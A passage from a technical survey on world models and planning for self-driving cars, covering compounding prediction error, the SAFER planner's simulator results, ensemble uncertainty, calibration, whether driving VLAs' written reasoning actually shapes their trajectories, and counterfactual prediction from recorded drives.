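Errors also build up as a model predicts further ahead, because many world models use each prediction as the input for the next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a worst-case limit, which can be written as follows:

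error after H steps ≤ e × (L^H − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

Here e is the largest error the model makes in one step, and L is the largest factor by which a step can multiply an existing error. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, e is 2 centimetres and L is 1.1, the limit on the error is 0.7 metres after 1.6 seconds and 8.9 metres after four. The plan's total score can be affected more than its predicted position, because every step's score depends on a position that is already wrong. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the error in the total can grow with the square of the horizon.

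Measured error can grow much more slowly as planners look further ahead. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted value of executed plans with the value the planners actually received in a simulated navigation task. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 points when the planners looked ten steps ahead, and by 2.41 to 2.56 points at thirty steps. Most of this excess was already present at ten steps, and the paper attributes it to how the long-term value estimate was trained, which favours high outcomes.

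### SAFER: learning from failures before choosing

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the *SAFER* driving planner to deal with this problem. It isn't a driving VLA and writes no text. Ten times a second, it imagines the outcomes of 270 sequences of steering and acceleration commands, each 1.6 seconds long. It averages the best 16 of the later candidates, giving more weight to higher scores, and carries out the first command of the averaged sequence.

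#### What the planner can lose

The researchers state the problem in terms of regret, the value lost by not choosing the truly best plan. They prove two results:

- average excess in the chosen plan's score ≥ average regret ≥ 0
- regret ≤ error for the chosen plan − error for the best plan

The first holds if the model's errors average zero for every fixed plan. The second holds for any errors, because the chosen plan scores at least as high as the plan with the highest true value. Each score is the true value plus an error, so the chosen plan's error must exceed the best plan's error by at least the difference in their true values.

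Suppose the best plan is worth 0.8 but scores 0.70, and another plan is worth 0.5 but scores 0.75. The planner picks the second and loses 0.3, which is within the limit set by the sum of the two scoring errors, 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Better predictions for the other 268 candidates wouldn't help, so the model needs to be accurate for the plans the search is likely to pick.

#### Staged failures and a price on risk

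Recordings of competent driving don't cover those places, so Qu and colleagues staged failures in the CARLA simulator. The drivers were an expert program and 13 weaker versions of a similar program, saved earlier in its training. The researchers added random errors to the commands, and sometimes made the expert brake late or wait when it should have moved off. They delayed braking only when the expert could still have stopped in time. The first dataset has 22 million steps and about 30,600 collisions. At every step, the expert also records what it would have done and rates how good the situation is, so the model learns what a mistake leads to and how to recover from it.

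A separate part of the network, the risk head, estimates the probability that a collision has happened by each imagined step. Trained on records alone, it could learn that braking causes crashes, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. The researchers therefore penalize it if adding braking to a plan raises the predicted risk. The planner then scores each candidate as follows:

score = predicted return − 50 × average predicted collision probability

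The return combines rewards over the 1.6 seconds with an estimate of the final situation's value. A collision that is certain from the first step lowers the return by about as much as the whole return of a good plan.

Finally, SAFER drives for a million steps (28 hours) in the simulator and uses the results to update its predictions of motion, reward and risk. It doesn't update the parts it can learn only from the expert.

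#### Results in CARLA

The researchers tested each version on 76 routes, three times each. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, such as 0.5 for each pedestrian hit. The last version also trained on 6.5 million extra steps, many of them with pedestrians stepping into the road.

| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
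|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert, no planning | 0.647 | 27.9 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Planning without the risk penalty | 0.620 | 31.7 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| Planning with the risk penalty | 0.702 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| After own driving, only motion predictions updated | 0.719 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 1.0 |
| After own driving, all three updated | 0.768 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| With extra pedestrian data | 0.801 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

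Comparing imagined outcomes didn't help by itself. The drop from 0.647 to 0.620 could be due to chance, but the planner ran four times as many red lights and changed its acceleration about six times as much from one step to the next. We would expect both from a planner that follows errors in its model, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

The risk penalty added 0.082 to the score, and learning from the model's own driving added a further 0.066. Updating only the motion predictions brought no significant gain, so much of the harmful error must have been in the scoring. The gain from learning from its own driving didn't extend to the two towns that supplied no training data.

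DreamerV3, an established method that learns a driving policy inside a world model, scored 0.82 after training on the same recorded data, which isn't significantly different from SAFER's 0.80. But it hit far fewer pedestrians, 1.1 per 100 kilometres compared with SAFER's 5.5. DreamerV3 doesn't compare plans while driving, and it had neither the expert's labels nor the extra million steps. Staged failures help a planner that compares outcomes, but these results don't show that comparing outcomes is the best way to use them.

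Both systems received an exact overhead map from the simulator instead of camera images, so the test excludes errors in perceiving the scene. SAFER still hit another vehicle about once every six kilometres.

#### Results in MetaDrive

A second test used 100 recorded traffic scenes in the simulator MetaDrive, once with the original traffic and once with an added vehicle that tries to cause a collision. SAFER earned the highest reward in both, at 53.4 and 49.0, largely because it got further along the road. Its crash rates were 18.6% and 31.4%, while the lowest rates among the other 14 methods were 15.1% and 25.1%. Braking can lead to a collision from behind because the traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle, so the researchers dropped the rule that braking mustn't raise the predicted risk while SAFER learned from its own driving.

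#### The collisions that remain

From one second before impact, the risk head gave at least 95% of recorded collisions a probability above 0.5, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 ordinary decisions. But these collisions came from its training data, and the head received the commands that had led to the crash.

In the 68 collisions SAFER had in CARLA, the median predicted risk stayed below 0.02 until impact. The risk head gave a probability above 0.5 during the last 1.6 seconds in only 4% of the vehicle collisions and 5% of the pedestrian collisions. The planner rejects plans that the risk head recognizes as dangerous, so the crashes that still happen are mostly ones the risk head missed, and the 4 to 5% doesn't measure how often it catches unsafe plans overall. In 315 moments when the risk head gave the imitation plan a probability above 0.5, the planner nearly always chose a plan with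 a lower predicted risk, and no collision followed within three seconds in 92% of these moments.

The low probabilities still contained some information. Two seconds before impact, the risk head gave a collision scene a higher probability than a safe one 89% of the time, and its output never reached 0.04 in the safe scenes. A much lower alarm threshold would have caught more collisions, but probably fewer than half at any given moment, because the median probability in collision scenes stayed below 0.02.

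#### Imagining change

Qu and colleagues also tested whether the model predicts how the scene will change or just carries the present forward. They compared its prediction of the scene 1.6 seconds ahead with a copy of its estimate of the current scene.

| What the model predicts | Random moments: imagined | Random moments: copied | Moments with a change: imagined | Moments with a change: copied |
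|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 93.5% | 90.8% | 76.7% | 2.7% |
| Pedestrian near the path | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| Vehicle ahead | 94.8% | 95.0% | 49.3% | 30.0% |

At random moments, the model's imagined outcome is about as accurate as a copy of its reading of the present, because little changes in 1.6 seconds. A model that can't predict any change could therefore score well on a test that used only random moments. When traffic lights do change, the model predicts the change correctly 77% of the time. For pedestrian changes, it is right at only eight more moments out of 150 than copying is, which could be chance. Copying can get a change right only when the model has misread the present, so the model evidently misreads pedestrians often at these moments. A self-check at a crossing depends on predicting pedestrians, and the evidence that the model can do this is weak.

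### Asking several models

The usual defence against model error is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on similar data. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls ensembles a practical remedy, because disagreement between the members suggests that a plan has left familiar territory. The planner can then subtract a penalty:

score = predicted value − c × disagreement

In the swerving example, suppose the planner takes its scores from one member and uses the others to measure disagreement. If the members' errors are independent, their predictions for a swerve have a spread of 0.5. With c set to 1, the chance that at least one of ten swerves scores higher than braking falls from 91% to 31%. But if all members share 90% of the error variance, the spread is only 0.16 and the chance falls only to 76%. If they share the whole error, the penalty is zero and the chance stays at 91%.

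Averaging the members' predictions has the same limit. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates that 12 judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges. SAFER averages five estimates of a plan's long-term value, but they share most of their network, so averaging them may remove little of the error.

#### When every member is wrong

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, directly tested disagreement between predictors on a simulated robot that pushes a block. They trained three predictors, then made unannounced changes to the simulation. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. The largest rise in disagreement,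 13%, came from a change in lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved.

The predictors had hardly learned to use the block's past motion, the only sign that the floor was slippery. When Khan and Šiljak removed that motion from the input, the prediction error barely changed. All three predictors therefore predicted an ordinary floor, so their predictions agreed. A larger or more varied ensemble would do the same if its members had not learned to use past motion either. The driving equivalent would be an icy road that looks wet. The experiment covers one task and three lightly trained predictors, but a fully trained predictor also made little use of past motion.

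The gap between the last prediction and what then happened did double on the slippery floor. A car could use this gap to slow down after a first large error, but not to judge a plan it hasn't started.

Disagreement also became less useful over longer horizons. Its rank correlation with the true error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 at step 15. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a possible reason in the kind of world model that Dreamer uses. In four simulated control tasks, imagined sequences that began in an unfamiliar state drifted back towards familiar ones. Disagreement fell as they drifted, even though the predictions moved further from the truth. The model also predicted rewards that were too high. In driving, an imagined skid might turn into ordinary driving halfway through. Khan and Šiljak didn't see this drift in their own model, so it doesn't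 affect every design.

Hidden road users are another problem. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of driving with a limited view, warns that the members of an ensemble trained to predict what the car can observe may agree even when the danger comes from a vehicle the car can't see.

#### Penalties that are the wrong size

A penalty based on disagreement also has to be large enough. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this on a released world model for a four-legged robot. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over a hundred steps, but the stated spread was too small. The true value fell within one spread of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. One cause was that every member received the group's average prediction as its next input, so their differences never accumulated. Letting each member continue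 from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. Rescaling the spread separately for each horizon corrected the 68% range but not the 95% range, and rare large errors matter most for collisions.

Raising c doesn't solve the problem, because a large penalty rules out every unfamiliar plan, including the good ones. If a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, a swerve may be the only way to avoid a collision, but a planner with a large c would reject it because it is rare. SAFER penalizes predicted collisions instead of uncertainty, so it doesn't rule out such a swerve. However, it gives no protection when the risk head is confidently wrong.

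### Looking less far ahead

A short horizon limits how much errors accumulate, but it may end before the danger appears. At the crossing from the earlier example, a car that accelerates gently from 30 km/h covers about 15 metres in SAFER's 1.6 seconds and hits nothing. It then has ten metres left at 36 km/h, and must brake at nearly five metres per second squared to stop in time. Whether the plan's score reflects this danger depends on how the planner estimates the value of the final situation. In SAFER that estimate comes from the expert, so it reflects how things would go if the expert took over, which may be better than how they would go with SAFER driving.

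*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes longer predictions possible by using ensembles of 100 models, arguing that the usual five are too few, and by adding a step to the network that limits how fast errors grow. This approach helps with errors that differ between models, but not with an error that all 100 share.

### Getting the odds right

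A model is calibrated if its predicted chances match real frequencies, so that 30% of the plans given a 30% collision risk lead to collisions. Driving world models aren't yet calibrated. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a set of imagined futures with what happened next in 200 recorded scenes. With 16 calibrated samples, the real outcome would fall outside their range in 11.8% of cases (2 in 17). It falls outside more often, so the models underestimate their uncertainty. In one case, chosen to illustrate the failure, the vehicle ahead braked, but it didn't brake in any future imagined by the model Orbis 2.

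With calibrated errors, a planner could correct its scores before choosing. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what was expected beforehand:

adjusted score = average + w × (score − average)

The weight w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, so it is low for manoeuvres the model predicts badly. If the average plan is worth 0.5, a familiar braking plan that scores 0.8 with a weight of 0.9 has an adjusted score of 0.77. An unusual swerve that scores 0.9 with a weight of 0.2 has an adjusted score of 0.58, so it now ranks below braking.

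*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes testing the whole planner instead. The test subtracts an allowance for model error and sparse training data from the planner's predicted advantage over a fixed action. The world model passes only if, after this subtraction, no fixed action beats the planner by more than a set tolerance. Both methods require a reasonable estimate of the model's error for each kind of manoeuvre, which is hardest to obtain for rarely driven manoeuvres.

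## Whether the written correction changes the path driven

A written self-check can be right and still leave the car on a dangerous path. At the crossing, the model might predict the collision and write "decelerate, then wait", but output a trajectory that keeps accelerating. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) edited a cyclist into a recorded scene. One driving VLA wrote that it should slow down, but its trajectory sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but its trajectory steered without braking.

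Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. A model can have one without the other. For example, learning to write explanations may improve the features a model uses to plan, even if its trajectory never depends on the explanation. A self-check that corrects a plan in words needs faithful reasoning, because the correction can't prevent a collision unless it changes the trajectory.

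### How text and trajectory can come apart

In some driving VLAs, the text can't affect the path. OmniDrive's planner, for example, doesn't receive the written reasoning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). The model produces the text and the trajectory in parallel from the same scene, so changing one wouldn't change the other, though they may often agree because both respond to, say, the same pedestrian. Tang and colleagues warn that such text can look like reasoning when it only justifies a separate planner's action.

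Other designs give the text a route to the trajectory:

- **AutoVLA** writes the trajectory as a series of motion tokens after the text, so each token can depend on the words before it.
- **ORION** condenses its reasoning into a single planning token, from which another component generates the path.
- **Alpamayo** uses one network to write the reasoning and a separate decoder to generate the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the decoder uses the reasoning as an input.

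But these routes only make it possible for the text to influence the path. The models also receive images and the car's recent motion, which are often enough to predict the next few seconds of ordinary driving. When they are, training does little to make the models use the text.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with different inputs. Their 50,000 examples came from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations. The table shows scores out of 100 for three-second plans.

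| Available to the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, recent motion, route and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Recent motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model did as well without images or reasoning as with both, so it must have relied mainly on continuing its recent motion. This also means the test contains few scenes where seeing the road makes a difference, and it can't show how much reasoning would help in such scenes.

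Song and colleagues then changed the inputs of trained models. When they replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. They also mirrored the car's recent sideways motion, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the text still supported the correct direction, but the trajectory followed the false motion.

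### Good answers don't predict good trajectories

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand why the car behaves as it does. The benchmark, released in September 2026, draws on 850 recorded scenes and classifies what is visible by its effect on the ego vehicle. At an intersection, a green light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant because the car should act differently if they step out, and a parked car off to the side is a distractor.

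The researchers used these labels to build 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also used a language model and a set of physical checks to produce 1,000 reference trajectories for the changed scenes, so these trajectories are plausible answers rather than records of what a driver did.

Of the ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models tested, the most accurate was Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, at 70.6% against a chance level of 45.8%. Four driving VLAs scored below chance, which may be partly because the benchmark counts answers in an unreadable format as wrong.

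Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to trajectory error in the original scenes (r = −0.1). If models that answered better also planned better, the correlation would be strongly negative. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the result rules out only a strong relationship. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether any particular model's text affects its path.

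The reference trajectories test this more directly, because the researchers describe a change in words and leave the images unchanged. UniDrive-VLA had the lowest error in the original scenes, at 0.68 metres, but its error rose to 2.90 metres on the 209 trajectories for questions about what would happen next if something changed.

### Replacing the text

The clearest way to test whether text affects a trajectory is to change only the text. Chembu and colleagues did this in a single scene, with the car accelerating through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five contradictory versions, including ones that called for emergency braking, a left turn or a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory didn't change, and OpenREAD's changed only when the researchers also hid the camera images.

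Chembu and colleagues conclude that current driving VLAs produce language in parallel with the trajectory, not as a step towards it, but one scene is too little evidence for such a general claim. The text also had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory when the researchers hid both the images and the car's recent motion, which left the model with almost no other input. The new text may never have reached the trajectory decoder.

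Two larger studies found that Alpamayo 1.5's driving does respond to its written reasoning. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they repeatedly replaced the model's reasoning with a false report of a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the model had driven 20.1 metres less than with its own reasoning. A false report of a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres. As a control, they used the same procedure to reinsert the model's own text and found no significant effect.

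New text also changed ORION's path, but not because of what the text meant. Text from a moment when the car had braked shortened the predicted three-second path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's stated intention matched its planned speed in at least 74% of cases in every type of scene, usually more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did. ORION's text and trajectory probably depend separately on the same images, so high agreement between them is not evidence that correcting the text would correct the path.

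If the trajectory follows the text, a mistaken self-check could turn a safe plan into a collision. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on a simulated road and told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model had stopped every time when it used its own reasoning. With the false text, it crashed in all four trials with a pedestrian near the kerb and in three of four with a pedestrian in the middle of the lane. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The effects may be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo was trained on real driving and the simulator's images were unfamiliar.

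#### Tests on real images

In an October 2026 study, Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four driving VLAs in recorded scenes. They tested three of the models on 349 driving events and the fourth, ORION, on 799 scenes. To isolate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they subtracted the change in trajectory caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the remaining change as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

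| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with the wrong meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more to the wrong meaning, as a model must for a written correction to work. This fits the results from CARLA and suggests that the single scene in CausalDriveBench wasn't typical.

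Even for Alpamayo 1.5, the text had at most a fifth of the effect of the cameras. But the cameras' effect was measured by blanking them, which is an extreme change, so a small share of that effect can still matter. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the trajectory by 2.1 metres on average, enough to make a car stop on a crossing instead of before it.

These experiments also insert statements that contradict the images, and a good driving model should ignore some of them. A real correction to an unsafe plan would usually agree with the images, so it might have a larger effect. None of the experiments measures how often a correct warning changes an unsafe trajectory, which is the rate that matters for a self-check.

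#### Removing the objects that the text names

Manalu and colleagues also edited every camera view to erase objects that a model had given as the reason for its manoeuvre, along with their shadows and reflections, and then ran the model again. This produced 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The new reasoning never described the erased object as still present, so the text does depend on the camera images. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text first described nudging right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the text described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed almost the same.

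In unedited scenes, the researchers compared the direction given in the text with the side where the trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory matched the text in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would produce.

The low figures for Alpamayo probably exaggerate the problem, because the comparison measures the trajectory's endpoint relative to the car, not to the lane. If the road bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up far to the right of its original heading. AutoVLA's score has a different weakness. Its trajectory hardly changes when the researchers change the stated decision, so its text seems to describe the path accurately but have little effect on it.

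### Training the words and the path to agree

Developers can reward a model for producing reasoning and trajectories that match. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning raised this consistency by 37%. Nguyen and colleagues found that false text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as it affected the released version of Alpamayo-R1. Of the two, only Alpamayo 1.5 had this kind of training, but it also has a stronger base model and more training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

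Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding such agreement ties a model's reasoning to ordinary driving and makes it worse at questions about unusual situations. On CausalDriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model they treat as its parent. OpenREAD, whose training graded its answers separately from its trajectories, scored only 2.3 points below its own parent. Chembu and colleagues didn't retrain any model to test their explanation.

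#### Better paths without better reasons

In a July 2026 study, Foutter and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning affects reasoning. An annotator compared Alpamayo's outputs from before and after this training on 200 samples, judging whether the two explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's trajectory was more accurate.

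Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the explanation had improved too. But the trained version often had the better trajectory even when its explanation had not improved or had become worse. The 200 samples were divided into categories with few cases in each, and the researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

#### A critic for each step

Their remedy is Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that judges whether the parts of an output fit together. It checks five links: from the scene to the description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the meta-action, and from both the justification and the meta-action to the trajectory. During reinforcement learning, the model receives approximately this reward, plus one for using the right format:

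reward = −(path error) + sum of log(probability that each link is consistent)

Because of the logarithm, one broken link lowers the reward sharply. If the critic's probability for a link falls from 90% to 10%, the reward drops by 2.2, as much as if the path error had grown by 2.2. The researchers trained a planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany.

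| Training reward | Path error | Justification fits the trajectory | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised agreement between the justification and the trajectory by 12 points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but its path error was about 4% higher. Nearly three in ten trajectories still didn't fit their justification. The gain may also be overstated, because Google's Gemini both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and graded the results, so the planner could have learned what Gemini rates as agreement.

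A harder test used 66 scenes with added hazards, such as a fire or a vehicle driving the wrong way. The Pinocchio-trained planner responded correctly in both words and trajectory in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. That difference could easily be chance, and every model failed in more than nine out of ten scenes.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't guarantee it. A planner can learn to write text that fits its trajectory without using that text to compute the trajectory.

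### Checking the words against the path on the road

A separate monitor can look for contradictions before the car carries out a plan. Yu and colleagues, who found that 26 of 100 Alpamayo 1.5 trajectories departed from sound reasoning, built one. The difficulty is that the text describes manoeuvres relative to the road, such as "keep lane", while the trajectory is a list of positions relative to the car. Their monitor translates between them as follows:

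1. It finds the lanes on a detailed map that the car could follow, and selects the route that fits the trajectory best.
2. It measures how far each waypoint lies to the left or right of the centre of that lane.
3. It gives these distances, the car's speed and acceleration, and the written reasoning to another AI model, the judge.
4. The judge rates the match from 1 to 5, and the monitor flags any plan that scores 1 or 2.

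In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. The lane curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, even though the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. A judge given only the waypoints called this a contradiction. When given the lane measurements, the judge correctly accepted the plan.

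The next table gives the results with Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge.

| What the monitor flags | Waypoints only | Waypoints and lane measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories that contradict the text | 18 of 26 | 21 of 26 |
| Trajectories that match the text | 15 of 74 | 4 of 74 |
| Unsafe trajectories | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Safe trajectories | 28 of 91 | 18 of 91 |

The better monitor catches 81% of contradictions, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 78% of unsafe plans, but with a false alarm rate of 20%, because many contradictions are harmless. The test included only nine unsafe plans, so the true catch rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 94%. The monitor typically flagged seven of another 15 unsafe plans, which the researchers picked from hazardous scenes.

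Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 produces a new plan every tenth of a second, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another of the judges, typically took 3.75 seconds to judge each one. Jev 1.14, which outputs a probability instead of writing an answer, took about a tenth of a second but flagged 38 of the 91 safe plans.

The monitor could wait for two flags in a row before raising an alarm. With a small Qwen model as the judge, this increased the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but reduced the share of contradictions caught from 88% to 60%. The tests used only recorded plans, so they couldn't measure whether acting on the alarms would prevent collisions.

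### Why agreement doesn't make a plan safe

The monitor's results apply only to reasoning that human annotators had judged sound. The annotators rejected a third of the original 150 outputs, mostly because the text described something that the images didn't support. A car on the road has no annotator to remove these cases. In one rejected output, Alpamayo 1.5 proposed nudging left to overtake, which risked hitting an oncoming car. Even a perfect consistency monitor would have approved this plan if the trajectory had matched it.

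A trajectory can also match sound reasoning and still be dangerous. This was true of two of the nine unsafe trajectories in the main test and five of the 15 from hazardous scenes. "Slow down for the pedestrian" is as coarse as the meta-action "decelerate", so a trajectory that stops too late can still match it. To catch this, a monitor would need to check where the car stops relative to the pedestrian, as well as whether its movement matches the words.

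Disagreement between the reasoning and the trajectory isn't always a fault either, since most of the trajectories that departed from sound reasoning were safe. If the reasoning is wrong, a trajectory that departs from it may be the better plan, as it was when Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for the car in its lane even though the reasoning it was given described the road as clear.

### When the trajectory follows the correction

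CF-VLA is the best example of a design that lets a written correction change the path. It generates the trajectory directly after the corrected meta-actions. In its training data, the final meta-actions are derived from the same human path that the model learns to produce, so the two always match. The meta-actions also include timing. An instruction to decelerate from 0.5 to 5.0 seconds gives the model information that the car's recent motion doesn't contain, whereas a general statement such as "continue straight" adds little.

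CF-VLA's trajectories respond to meta-actions. When the version without a self-check was given the expert's meta-actions, its minADE fell by about 43%. But in some of the examples that Peng and colleagues published, the final trajectory doesn't fully carry out a revised lane change. Harmful corrections seem to affect the trajectory too. When the researchers forced CF-VLA to check every plan, its meta-actions moved further from the expert's and its trajectories became less accurate.

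## Imagining what would have happened in a recorded drive

A self-check predicts what may happen if the car brakes now. After a drive, an engineer may instead want to know what would have happened if the car had braked. Only the engineer's question is counterfactual in the strict sense. The recording shows how the episode turned out, and a correct answer has to use that information.

### Three levels of causal question

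The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

| Level | What it concerns | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What tends to occur together | How often do cars that brake hard at this crossing crash? |
| Intervention | The effect of an action | How likely is a crash if the car brakes hard now? |
| Counterfactual | A different action in an episode that has already happened | Would yesterday's crash have happened if the car had braked a second earlier? |

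Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate the levels with an invented drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and most of those who get it are resistant. The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have survived with it. The answer is about 2%, but no experiment could measure this because those patients have already died.

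Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level of the causal hierarchy are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level. A world model could therefore predict the effect of every action perfectly and still not be enough to determine what would have happened in yesterday's drive if the car had acted differently.

*CG-World* (2026), a dataset for world models, counts a simulated alternative as a strict counterfactual only if it starts from a fully recorded episode and keeps the outside circumstances fixed. By this standard, the self-checks described so far, including CF-VLA's despite its name, work at the level of intervention.

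### A car that emerges from a side street

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, apply the distinction to driving. In their main example, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection, and a red car then emerges from a side street. They want to know what the camera would have recorded if the ego vehicle had accelerated. A world model normally makes the first of these predictions, but the question calls for the second:

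- direct prediction: p(Y | H, a')
- counterfactual prediction: p(Y_a' | H, F+)

The symbols mean the following:

- p( … | … ) is the probability of what stands before the bar, given what stands after it.
- H is the shared history, meaning the video and the car's motion up to the moment when the action changes.
- a' is the alternative action, here acceleration, as a series of positions and headings.
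- Y is the video that follows the history. Y_a' is the video that would have followed in this particular episode under a'.
- F+ is the rest of the recording, which shows what happened after the history under the action the car really took.

If the red car first appears in F+, a model that receives only H and a' has no information about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car emerges in 5% of approaches like this one, and that accelerating would then cause a crash. An accurate direct prediction gives acceleration a 5% risk, so 19 out of 20 generated videos show no crash. But in this recording a car did emerge, so the counterfactual risk is 100%. An engineer who watched one of those 19 videos would wrongly conclude that accelerating would have been harmless.

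Even a model with no faults would make this omission, because 5% is the right answer to the question about the future. Vista's missed collisions, described earlier, were mostly due to a fault in the model.

Pearl's recipe for answering the counterfactual question has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use the whole recording to infer what the world was like, including things that were hidden at first, such as the red car and the moment it set off.
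2. **Action.** Replace the recorded action with the alternative.
3. **Prediction.** Work out what follows in the inferred world.

The survey *World Models* points out that abduction has to recover the episode's chance events as well as its starting state. Rerunning a simulation from the same start with new random events doesn't show what would have happened in the recorded drive.

### Testing world models with matched replays

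A real drive happens only once, so nobody can record the true counterfactual. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore released a benchmark built in the CARLA simulator, which can replay the same world with a different action. They ran each of 186 cases three times:

1. In the recorded drive, another vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead.
2. In the true counterfactual, the ego vehicle accelerates, slows down or stops, and the other vehicle moves exactly as before.
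3. In the event-free run, the ego vehicle takes the same alternative action, but the other vehicle never makes its move.

The runs share 1.5 seconds of history and differ over the next second. To score a generated video, the researchers use an image network to measure how similar its frames are to those of the second and third runs:

preference = similarity to the true counterfactual − similarity to the event-free run

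recovered fraction = (preference + d) ÷ 2d

Here d is 1 minus the similarity between the two reference runs. The recovered fraction is 0 for the event-free run, 1 for the true counterfactual, and 0.5 for a video equally similar to both. Suppose the two runs have a similarity of 0.90, and a generated video has a similarity of 0.80 to the true counterfactual and 0.84 to the event-free run. The video's preference is −0.04 and d is 0.10, so the recovered fraction is 0.30.

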